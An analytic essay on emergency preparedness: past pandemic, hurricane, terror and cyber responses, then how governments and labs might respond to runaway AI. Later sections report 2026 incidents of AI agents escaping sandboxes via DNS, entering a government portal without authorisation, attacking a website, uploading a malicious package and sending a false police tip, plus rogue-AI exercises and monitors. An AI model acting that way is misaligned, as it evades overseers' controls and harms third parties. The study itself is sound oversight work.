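Most of the index covers laboratories, hospitals, infrastructure and the quality of government rather than plans, so a good score can't show that planning worked. Ledesma and colleagues also tested the parts of the index separately. The table gives the change in the death ratio associated with a score 5 points higher, after adjusting for income. The intervals allow for the large number of tests.

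| Part of the index | Change in death ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Whole index | −0.21 | −0.37 to −0.06 |
| National public health emergency plan | −0.05 | −0.11 to 0.01 |
| Exercising response plans | −0.11 | −0.29 to 0.06 |
| Emergency response operation | −0.06 | −0.16 to 0.04 |
| Government effectiveness | −0.21 | −0.32 to −0.10 |
| Public confidence in government | −0.08 | −0.14 to −0.02 |

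The intervals for plans, exercises and emergency operations all include zero, while the interval for a broader emergency planning score narrowly excludes it. All the estimates point towards fewer deaths, and the one for exercises is very imprecise, so the results do not prove that plans are useless. But citing the study as evidence that written plans saved lives overstates its findings.

Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, think people expect too much of these scores when they test them against total deaths over two years, because that total hides the timing of decisions and differences within a country. They see capacity as necessary but not sufficient, because leaders have to use it and people have to trust them. The claim that capacity isn't sufficient fits the evidence well. The claim that it is necessary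 is harder to defend, since Bollyky and colleagues list Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic among countries with low scores and low adjusted rates of both infection and death. Either some capacity that the index measures wasn't necessary, or the estimates for those countries are wrong.

### Britain's plan for influenza

Britain was near the top of the ranking but still unready. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *Module 1* (2024), examined the national strategy of 2011, which planners had written for influenza. According to the inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief*, the strategy was outdated and couldn't be adapted to what happened in 2020. City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry* quotes the report's finding that the government "virtually abandoned" the strategy when it first faced the virus.

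The larger mistake was the strategy's aim. It concentrated on coping with the effects of a pandemic and treated a certain amount of illness and death as inevitable, according to The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*. Nobody had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or lockdowns. A plan for the wrong virus might still have helped if it had included ways to slow the spread of any virus.

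Officials had one good warning, Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal in October 2016 for a severe influenza pandemic. It began in the seventh week of the outbreak, when the virus was already widespread, and found that Britain's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The exercise succeeded in exposing a serious weakness more than three years before Covid-19. But witnesses told the inquiry, and Peters reported in *Lloyd*, that Whitehall kept the lessons from local government. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, later found that the government had fully dealt with only 8 of the 22 lessons by June 2020.

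The inquiry now wants a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. Governments would publish the findings within three months and an action plan within six, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. These deadlines address the right failure. The inquiry had access to documents and witnesses, so its account of what the plan lacked is reliable. The number of lives a better plan would have saved is much less certain, because ministers' decisions in 2020 also affected the death toll.

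### South Korea after MERS

South Korea had a more relevant warning. In 2015 a traveller returned from the Middle East with MERS, another coronavirus, and the resulting outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38. Tests were scarce, and for weeks the government didn't tell the public which hospitals were affected. Afterwards, lawmakers let officials authorise new tests quickly in an emergency and use personal data to trace contacts. The government also strengthened its disease control agency.

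The agency kept practising too. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the agency's experts had held a tabletop exercise in December 2019 about a family who came home from China with an unknown pneumonia. On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four confirmed cases, officials met test manufacturers at Seoul's main railway station and promised them rapid approval. They authorised the first commercial test eight days later. By the end of 2021 South Korea had recorded about 11 Covid-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with about 250 in the United States.

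South Korea had prepared mostly legal powers, staff and working relationships, and officials still had to improvise. When a large outbreak filled the hospitals of Daegu, some patients died at home while waiting for a bed. Officials then turned dormitories and training centres into supervised accommodation for people with mild illness, which freed beds for the sickest.

One country's experience isn't enough to determine how much of this success came from preparation. MERS had also made the public more willing to wear masks and cooperate with contact tracing, and the country was easier to close off than most of Europe. The test approvals are the most convincing evidence for preparation, because it is easy to trace how an earlier failure led to a new power and then to a faster response.

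### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004 about 300 officials spent five days in Louisiana working through an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, the storm flooded New Orleans, destroyed more than 500,000 buildings and killed over 60,000 people. Thirteen months later Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in much the same way. Katrina killed well over 1,000 people, far fewer than in the exercise, and tens of thousands waited for days in the Superdome, in the convention centre and on raised roads.

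Two congressional investigations in 2006, the House's *A Failure of Initiative* and the Senate's *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared*, found that the planners had never finished their work. The Senate committee found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had postponed one follow-up session because it lacked about $15,000 in travel money. Louisiana's transport department had accepted responsibility in writing for moving people without cars, but its head told investigators that the department had done nothing to fulfill that responsibility.

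Other preparations worked. Search teams used an idea from the exercise and took people by boat to the nearest high ground, so the boats could go straight back for more. This probably saved lives, but the buses that were meant to collect those people came late. The state had also redesigned its evacuation routes after bad traffic jams during Hurricane Ivan in 2004, so that traffic leaving the city could use both sides of the motorways. More than a million people got out before Katrina arrived.

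Officials foresaw the Katrina disaster with unusual accuracy, but their foresight achieved little wherever nobody had the vehicles, the money or a clear duty to act. The road plan succeeded because a real evacuation had exposed its faults a year earlier and the state had fixed them, so it would be wrong to conclude from Katrina that planning failed.

### Manhattan on 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, New York lost the emergency operations centre it needed to respond to the attacks. The centre was on the 23rd floor of 7 World Trade Center. Staff evacuated it in the morning, and the building collapsed that afternoon. Within days the city was running a larger centre on a pier in the Hudson River.

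*Elements of Resilience After the World Trade Center Disaster* (2003), by the sociologists James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf, who observed the response, describes how New York City replaced its emergency operations centre. The attack destroyed the centre's room and equipment but left most of the organisation intact. The city had no equivalent backup site, so it improvised a new centre on a pier. The pier was available and partly equipped because the city was about to use it for a drill on distributing medicine, scheduled for 12 September. Officials also knew what such a centre needed and whom to call, because they had exercised together and handled earlier emergencies.

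Meanwhile ferries, tugs and tour boats evacuated an estimated 300,000 to 500,000 people from the southern end of Manhattan in about nine hours. There was no plan for an evacuation like this. Captains began it on their own, and the Coast Guard then asked all available boats to help and worked with the harbour pilots to direct them. In *American Dunkirk* (2016), Kendra and Wachtendorf attribute the success to what people had learned in their ordinary work. The crews knew the harbour and one another, and Coast Guard officers knew the safety rules well enough to judge which ones they could relax.

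This is the best case for improvisation in the record, and the improvisers were people with boats, licences and years of practice. They were also lucky with the weather, and most of the people they rescued could walk to the water. In an AI crisis, the engineers who keep cloud services running might play a role similar to that of the harbour crews. They already deal with each other when something breaks, but government officials are much less likely to know them.

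### WannaCry and the untested plan

On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry began locking computers around the world and demanding a ransom. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and infected 595 general practices. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the Department of Health had a plan for cyberattacks that assigned roles to national and local bodies. The Department had never tested the plan locally, and when an attack came, it was not immediately clear who should lead. The attack began in the morning, and hospitals reported it to various organisations, including the local police. NHS England declared a major incident at 4 pm and became the single point of coordination at 6:45 pm, when it activated its general emergency arrangements.

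National bodies couldn't reach many hospitals by email, because the attack had disabled it or the hospitals had switched it off as a precaution. Planners could have foreseen this. Staff used their own phones and WhatsApp instead, which worked well. Of the 80 affected trusts, 46 had no recorded infection. Some of these hadn't received central advice in time, so they shut down systems on their own initiative and went back to pen and paper.

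The health service's ordinary emergency procedures worked better than its cyber plan. They put urgent care first, and 20 of the 25 infected acute hospital trusts kept treating emergency patients throughout the weekend. National staff also went out to help, including 54 from NHS Digital, the service's technology body. This supports investing in general capacity. But the health service also had some luck, because most general practices were about to close for the weekend and an independent security researcher found a way to stop the program that evening.

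Prevention would have achieved more than better coordination, since several hours of clearer leadership wouldn't have unlocked any computers. Every infected organisation was using Windows software that was out of date or no longer supported, and NHS Digital had sent alerts about the flaw in March and April. It had also inspected the cybersecurity of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed, but it could not make them fix anything. The auditors have good evidence of the confusion, but we can't tell from it how many appointments a rehearsed plan would have saved.

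### Do exercises improve real performance?

Institutions usually test their plans with exercises, but the evidence that exercises work is thin. *Effectiveness of hospital staff mass-casualty incident training methods* (Hsu et al., 2004) reviewed 21 studies and concluded that drills could help hospital staff learn disaster procedures, but that the evidence was limited and training needed more rigorous evaluation. *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina et al., 2017) reviewed a wider set of studies. Participants generally reported that they knew more and felt more confident, but few researchers had checked whether they then did better in a real emergency.

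Participants' confidence is a poor substitute for that check. People may feel readier because they learned what to do, or because they spent a pleasant day with colleagues on a scenario that the organisers designed to go well. A good exercise might even lower confidence, as Cygnus should have. Real emergencies are also too rare and too different from one another for researchers to compare large numbers of organisations that did and didn't rehearse.

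In May 2016 Manchester's emergency services rehearsed their response to a terrorist attack. The police officer who was supposed to coordinate them had too much to do and failed to keep the other services informed. A year later a bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. Again the officer in that role was overwhelmed, and fire crews took more than two hours to reach the scene. The public inquiry found that the police had known of this weakness and had not corrected it.

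Exercises are quite good at finding faults, which is reason enough to hold them. They plausibly also help people perform better, but this has been poorly tested. In either case, most of the benefit depends on someone having the money and authority to fix what the exercise finds.

### Fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argues that organisations sometimes write "fantasy documents", plans that reassure regulators and the public that a danger is under control when nobody knows how to control it. The people who write these plans may believe them. Clarke expects such plans when an organisation has little relevant experience but still has to appear competent.

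One example is the oil industry's plan for a huge spill in Alaska's Prince William Sound. The industry promised to recover much of the oil, although nobody had ever done that after a spill that large in open water. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, crews recovered only a small part of its oil. Clarke also discusses American plans to evacuate cities before a nuclear war, which relied on comparisons with natural disasters.

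Pandemic plans have had a milder form of the problem. *Pandemic Preparedness*, a study of national plans in the Americas, cites earlier reviews of plans in Ghana and Europe that both found mismatches between what the plans described and what the countries could do.

The first two signs in this table come from Clarke's argument, and the other two from the cases above.

| Sign of a fantasy document | Example | What to ask about a plan for the runaway model |
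|---|---|---|
| Success depends on something nobody has done | Recovering most of a huge oil spill | Has anybody ever removed every copy of a program from several cloud providers at once? |
| The planners treat a strange event as a familiar one | Evacuating cities before a nuclear war | Did they take a plan for ordinary hackers and add the word "AI"? |
| A task belongs to somebody who lacks the means | Louisiana's transport for people without cars | Can the lead agency order a shutdown, and does it have engineers on duty? |
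| Nobody acts on the results of tests | Exercise Cygnus | Who fixed the problems that the last exercise found, and by when? |

Clarke's charge of fantasy can be taken too far. Britain's influenza strategy failed badly, but it drew on real experience of influenza, so it was closer to a sincere plan for a different problem. A plan that contains some fantasy may also have useful parts, such as an accurate list of contacts. The danger is greatest when a government believes the fantasy parts and therefore does less to prevent a disaster.

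### From these cases to AI

The preparations that helped had usually made concrete changes before the crisis. South Korean officials could already approve tests quickly, Louisiana had redesigned its roads, and New York's agencies had worked together. Where preparation failed, institutions often lacked practical things that had been written down but never provided, such as buses or a known leader. Plans also helped more when they provided capabilities that people could use in several ways. A testing industry is useful against many viruses, but a strategy for living with influenza was little use to a government that decided to suppress a different disease.

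That pattern is plausible, but it comes from a few famous cases. Investigators look harder for failed plans after a disaster than after a success, and a plan that prevents a crisis may leave nothing to investigate. The cross-country studies avoid this problem, but they can't separate the effects of plans from the effects of everything else that well-governed countries have.

The lessons apply best to AI-assisted cyberattacks and engineered outbreaks, where responders would do much of the same work as in past attacks and outbreaks. During WannaCry, declaring an incident took most of a working day, so in a faster attack it would be even more important for a health service to know who is in charge and have a way to communicate without email.

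The lessons from disasters, pandemics and cyberattacks apply less well to an AI agent that has escaped, even a limited one. Officials can test their arrangements with cloud providers, as the NHS could have tested its plan, but they would learn little from those tests about whether the agent would get around the response.

The record contains almost no evidence that advance plans would work for an AI system far more capable than its operators, and people can't rehearse against an opponent that doesn't exist yet. Nobody has ever contained such a system, so any government plan that promises to do so would show the first of Clarke's signs, however carefully officials wrote it.

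## Is there time to improvise? Exercises and the incidents of 2026

During WannaCry, English health officials took most of a working day to establish a single point of coordination. Whether a government can afford a delay like that depends on how fast the harm grows. If harm doubles every *d* hours, a delay of *D* hours multiplies it by

2^(*D*/*d*)

Suppose officials take a day to settle who has the authority to act. If the harm doubles every 6 hours, it grows 16-fold during that day (2^4). If it doubles every 10 days, it grows by about 7% (2^0.1). Arrangements that cut the delay from a day to an hour would limit the growth to about 12% in the first case but would hardly matter in the second.

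Both doubling times are invented. A self-spreading computer program could double in 6 hours or less, and so might a model that uses each machine it takes over to find the next. Ten days is closer to the doubling time of a slowly spreading disease, which would usually leave officials time to meet. A pathogen designed to spread quickly might fall in between.

The formula also counts every hour of delay equally, whether people haven't noticed the problem, are arguing about who is in charge, or are looking for the engineer who can switch the machines off.

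The formula fails for some threats. Model weights are lost all at once when stolen, so an hour's delay can be disastrous before the theft but may matter little afterwards. Growth also slows when few vulnerable machines are left to attack. The formula assumes that acting sooner helps, but officials who disconnect the wrong network in the first hour add to the harm.

### RAND's robot insurgency

RAND ran a tabletop exercise called Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and had between 11 and 14 participants, who played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations.

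In the first turn, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and they don't communicate with anyone.

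Participants in all four runs wanted to know who was behind the attack before they acted decisively. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks, which the United States could hardly ask for while mobilising against China.

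If the harm doubled every 6 hours, waiting a week for the answer would multiply it by 2^28, or about 270 million. In practice, the agents would run out of machines to take over long before then. At anything near that speed, the useful measures are those officials can take without knowing the culprit. Participants suggested hardening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

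They called these "no-regret" options because they made sense no matter who was responsible. Mengesha and colleagues use a stricter test, in which they also consider harm to bystanders.

The players also lacked a plan for carrying out such measures. They wanted to identify, track and shut down compromised systems, but thought the United States hadn't worked out how to do this or built the means. They didn't know which infrastructure to unplug first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Many of the robots might be foreign-made, so a shutdown could depend on companies outside the country. The players also wanted a back channel to China, communications that the agents couldn't compromise, and fast access to AI specialists. In two of the runs, they worried about the public's reaction.

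A two-hour game can show which questions experienced people ask first and where their answers conflict. For example, the argument over China came up in every run, and a planner might not have expected it to dominate. But the players' wish for a plan is weaker evidence than it looks. RAND designed the exercise to find out which capabilities and playbooks people would want, so the players were likely to want some.

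The game also can't show how long a real response would take. The script revealed the culprit after a week, and players didn't have to find an engineer, persuade a company's lawyers or carry out an order. None of the four groups started with a plan, so we can't compare groups with and without one. RAND intends to give some future players playbooks or a way to attribute the attack quickly, which would be a better test of preparation.

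### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's incidents give some real response times. On 19 July 2026 the company noticed suspicious activity on its internal systems and halted its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had connected the activity to the break-in at Hugging Face.

The authority to stop was already in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires safeguards even during development if a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability. Under the framework, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee provides oversight. In early August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. The company slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet its stricter security requirements,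 according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI had to improvise most of the practical response. After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped using its frontier models in any research run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

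The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security. Some of this computing power and engineering time would have been necessary whenever OpenAI did the work, but doing it earlier might have avoided the sudden stop.

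In August OpenAI also described a new rule for the most serious alerts. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This kind of decision right is useful because it sets a default for when the teams are unsure whether an alert is real.

A month later, on 20 September, another agent reached the outside internet during training. It was trying to identify the author of a blog post with only a stored copy of the web, but it discovered that DNS, the system for looking up internet addresses, still had a connection to the outside. It used DNS to pass questions to a public chatbot. After the chatbot correctly named the capital of France, the agent sent 18 more questions. Most contained clues about the blog post, and four asked how to get fuller access to the web.

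OpenAI's monitoring worked fairly well this time. It detected the access after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Mediafax's Romanian news story *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. But the run didn't stop automatically, as it was expected to, and staff were confused about whether they should stop it themselves. They stopped it about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, they missed the deadline by about two hours.

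The harm was slight, and OpenAI called the incident much less severe than some earlier ones. The slow response was still a bad sign, because the company owned the machines, had staff watching, and had spent the previous two months preparing for this kind of event. It didn't need a court order or another company's cooperation.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's November safety statement. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, notes that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face incident were not enough. OpenAI's argument for why the run was safe (its "safety case") had assumed that the agent couldn't reach the live internet. The company added two independent layers of blocking, either of which would have prevented this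 escape.

By November OpenAI also had a central way to stop its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains the halt system, which tracks every research job that runs a model and stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the halt system fails. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't have to build it into each job. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's wider defences, from isolated training environments to monitoring after release.

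The 35 seconds start when somebody decides to halt the agent. In September most of the delay came before that decision, so a clear rule about when to use the switch would have helped much more than a faster switch. If detection had taken just as long but OpenAI had had the 30-minute rule and the new halt system, it would have stopped the agent after about 49 minutes instead of about 168. If harm had been doubling every half hour, it would have grown about 3-fold instead of nearly 50-fold.

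A faster response is possible. Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar problem in July, when an OpenAI model it was testing used real external accounts and services outside the limits of the test. On 28 July the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. The institute could act without anyone else's permission, and according to OpenAI, its staff stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it.

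### What nobody noticed

Most of the other incidents lasted much longer because nobody knew about them. On 18 June an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines got into an Australian government health portal without authorisation and opened both public and private files. Australian officials said it had not accessed anyone's personal data. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered the intrusion 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the Australian government 30 days after that, on 10 September.

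Those 30 days are harder to excuse than the first 54, because by then OpenAI knew something had happened. It had no settled criteria for disclosing unauthorised activity that fell short of a security breach, and did not publish a framework for tracking and disclosing misbehaviour until 16 September. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that the company acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after outsiders had reported them.

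Anthropic was also slow to detect trouble but quick to act on it. Its earliest known incidents date from April 2026, but it began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations roughly three months later, on 23 July, two days after the Hugging Face attack became public. It stopped all such evaluations the same day, after finding transcripts in which its model Claude might have reached the internet.

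Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the environment connected. The models had not set out to escape, but one attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Another uploaded a malicious software package, which a security company and 14 other systems installed, according to TechRadar. A plan for rogue AI might have missed this problem, because the main fault was a misunderstanding between two organisations about what had been disconnected and by whom. A joint check before the test would probably have found it.

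One of Anthropic's models had sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, five days before that review began, but nobody noticed until late September. The company was looking for misbehaviour during most of that time, but its first review concentrated on cybersecurity tests, and a made-up crime tip doesn't look like hacking. The company later greatly expanded its search, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

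Anthropic could reconstruct events months later and tell the affected organisations only because it had kept the transcripts, but it had no system that read them in time. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company has since built to recognise when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This avoids the confusion OpenAI had in September, because the task stops before anyone has to decide. The classifier would do little about a false tip sent through a connection that the model was supposed to have.

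### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Detecting a crisis and deciding quickly how to respond are not enough if nobody can repair the damage. Ordinary cybersecurity already has this problem, and AI makes it worse by finding software flaws faster than maintainers can fix them.

Anthropic tried to prepare for this by restricting the release of Claude Mythos Preview, with a programme called Project Glasswing. Letting defenders use a powerful model while keeping it from the general public gives them time, but the programme also left a backlog of unfixed flaws. Finding a flaw in a hospital's software does not make the hospital safer until the flaw is repaired, and the hospital may be less safe if attackers learn of it before then.

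OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. It also lists underfunded maintenance and recovery among problems that have persisted for decades. OpenAI sells the models it wants defenders to use, but the point about maintenance doesn't depend on its products. More capable models can find flaws and increasingly suggest repairs, but somebody at a hospital or water company still has to test the repair and install it without interrupting service.

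The US government has started to address part of this. Its Gold Eagle Initiative, announced in the summer, is meant to help public agencies and companies share information about threats and how to fix them, according to National Law Review's *Technological Shifts Compel New Executive Orders for AI and Quantum Computing*. Sharing a fix takes much less work than having every organisation develop its own, but it doesn't provide the staff to install the fix, and a government can't improvise that capacity at short notice.

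### Where the time went

| Case | Before detection | After detection | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent that reached a chatbot | About 15 minutes | About 2.5 hours to stop the run; 11 days of paused work | Decision |
| OpenAI agent in the Australian portal | 54 days | 30 days to tell the government | Detection, then the decision to notify |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations | About three months for the earliest incidents | Evaluations stopped the same day | Detection |
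| Anthropic's false police tip | 72 days | – | Detection |
| Flaws found through Project Glasswing | – | Many still unfixed | Repair |

Detection was the most common bottleneck, so new emergency powers would have made little difference in most of these cases. A minister can't use a power to shut down an AI system until somebody knows it is misbehaving. This is a reason to spend first on monitoring, on logs that an agent can't alter, and on a quick way to warn outsiders. These are also preparations, but emergency planners often start with command structures instead.

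The cases also partly support responding to a crisis and learning from it. OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered weaknesses through failures and improved their safeguards as a result. But OpenAI's second escape happened through a gap that its improvements after the first had missed. OpenAI could learn from the second escape without serious harm because the agent was only seeking help with a search task.

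These incidents are a poor guide to a fast-growing crisis. Nothing in them seems to have spread by doubling every few hours. If the harm in the Australian case had doubled every 6 hours, it would have doubled 216 times before OpenAI noticed, which is impossible for any real harm. The companies could also act without asking anyone, because they controlled the computers their agents ran on. And they found most of the incidents in their own records, so any agent that left no trace is missing from the list.

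People had time to improvise in the slow incidents once somebody had noticed them. The evidence about an AI system that copies itself across several companies' machines still comes mostly from arithmetic and RAND's games, and both suggest that waiting for certainty could be very damaging. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that safeguards have to work as fast as the agents. In practice, that means deciding beforehand what happens while people are still unsure. A company can do this fairly easily for its own training runs, where a false alarm wastes some research time.

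## Who may decide, and on what trigger

OpenAI could stop its own training runs because it controlled them. Officials would find it harder to order a company to suspend a model that hundreds of millions of people already use, because they don't run the company and a false alarm would cut off all its customers. Lawmakers in several places want a "kill switch" for this purpose. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that it is still unclear who would activate it, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

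Decision rights for such an order have to answer four questions:

- Who declares that there is a crisis?
- Who may order which measure? Slowing a model down or blocking one capability is much milder than cutting everybody off.
- How much evidence do they need?
- Who reviews the order, and how does it end?

In June 2026 the US government answered all four for two real models, mostly as it went along.

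### The order of 12 June

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at 5:21 pm on a Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, calls the directive the first use of export controls on access to an AI model.

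Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter is fast because it needs no public consultation, but it fitted this case badly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users from countries such as Russia and China, while the order covered all foreign nationals. It is also doubtful that answering questions over the internet counts as exporting a model, because the user never receives the weights. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law clearly covered it.

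The two sides disagreed about the evidence. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards, that this amounted to a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the letter gave no details, and that with the bypass it had seen, Fable found only a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Each side had an interest in its own version, and outsiders had no official finding to check either version against.

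The order ended through negotiation. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that Commerce let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again after about two weeks. The remaining controls ended on 1 July. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* lists what Anthropic had agreed to by then, including reporting malicious activity and coordinating with the government on future models.

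Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because there was no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of "preparatory work" and expert staff, according to PYMNTS. Khan is not a neutral judge of the Trump administration, but his criticism fits what happened.

The order came quickly, so it doesn't support the fear that a government without an AI law would be unable to act. But export law sorts people by nationality, and the danger depended on what they did with the model. If the bypass was as serious as officials believed, an American criminal could have used it too, and the order as written would not have cut off that person's access.

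### One commander and a structure that grows

Commerce was dealing with one company. In a larger crisis, several agencies and companies would act at once, and somebody would have to direct them. Many emergency services use the Incident Command System, which Californian fire services developed in the 1970s to fight wildfires that involved several agencies. Nash, in *The Incident Command System*, cites FEMA's description of the system as a standard framework that lets people from different organisations work in a common hierarchy.

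Under the system, one commander is in charge and everyone else reports to a single supervisor, so nobody gets conflicting orders. Each supervisor usually directs three to seven people. If each directs five, the three levels below the commander contain 155 people (5 + 25 + 125).

The structure also grows with the incident. The commander can appoint people to run operations, planning, logistics and finance, but as Vendrell notes, one person can do all these jobs in a small incident. If the runaway model appears at night, the engineer who spots it is in command for the first few minutes. When copies turn up at a second cloud provider, a more senior colleague takes over and gives the engineer one part of the work.

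When several bodies have legal responsibility, their representatives form a unified command. They agree on one set of objectives and one head of operations, and each body keeps its own powers. If a cloud provider wanted to delete the model's account and police wanted to watch it, they would have to settle their disagreement before anyone acted.

Fire crews improvise within this system. Bigley and Roberts (2001), in *The Incident Command System*, studied how a large Californian fire department used it. (Karlene Roberts had also worked on the aircraft carrier studies.) They found that commanders built up the structure as a fire developed, moved people between roles, and pulled everyone back to start again when an approach failed. Authority could move to a junior person who knew more about the problem, without a formal change of command. Crews could depart from standard procedure if they kept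 to the commander's goals and didn't endanger other crews. This worked only if everyone shared an up-to-date understanding of the fire, so officers put a lot of effort into maintaining it.

Bigley and Roberts studied one department whose members had trained together, and didn't compare its results with those of departments organised differently. Buck, Trainor and Aguirre looked at teams whose members were less familiar with one another in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (2006), which draws on search-and-rescue work in nine disasters. They concluded that the system works best when its users already form a community, the tasks are routine for them, and few new groups emerge to help.

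An AI emergency would probably be closer to the second case. Cyber teams and fire services know the system, but an AI company's researchers may never have used it or met the officials they would work with. Joint exercises could fix some of this. The system also creates no legal powers, so an incident commander can't get a cloud provider to switch off machines unless the provider agrees or a law requires it.

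### Triggers that need no decision

Stock exchanges use a formula to decide when to halt trading in an emergency. After the crash of October 1987, American exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which stop all trading when prices fall by a set percentage from the previous day's close. China tried a similar system in January 2016.

| | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading stops for the day |
|---|---|---|
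| United States (S&P 500 index) | At a fall of 7%, and again at 13%, if before 3:25 pm | At a fall of 20% |
| China, January 2016 (CSI 300 index) | At a move of 5% | At a move of 7% |

The American 7% limit stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as investors reacted to Covid-19. The index didn't fall as far as 13% on any of them. A study by the exchanges and other market participants concluded that the pauses had calmed the market without doing harm. That may be right, though the exchanges were assessing their own system and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without the pauses.

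China's version lasted four trading days. The index hit both limits on the first day, 4 January, and again on 7 January, when the exchanges closed for the day within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the system that night. Investors who expected the market to close probably rushed to sell while they could, which pushed prices towards the limit. The two limits were also only two percentage points apart, so after the first pause a small further fall ended trading for the day. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how having a limit can make prices more likely to reach it.

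A fixed trigger saves time and leaves less room for favouritism. But it works for shares because everyone can see the same index, second by second, and because a 15-minute pause does little harm. AI has no such index. A company that knew the threshold might classify an incident just below it, and an attacker might deliberately stay below it. Officials with discretion can respond to cases like these, but they need time to decide, and critics will suspect their motives, as happened in June.

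The amount of evidence officials need should depend on what the order costs. Suspending a model is worthwhile on average if

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *H* is the harm the suspension would prevent and *C* is its cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suspension costs users $50 million a day and would prevent $5 billion of harm. A one-day pause is then worthwhile if *p* is above 1%, but a two-week suspension costs $700 million and needs a *p* above 14%. This favours combining the two approaches. A fixed trigger could start a short pause on thin evidence, and a named official would have to produce better evidence to extend it.

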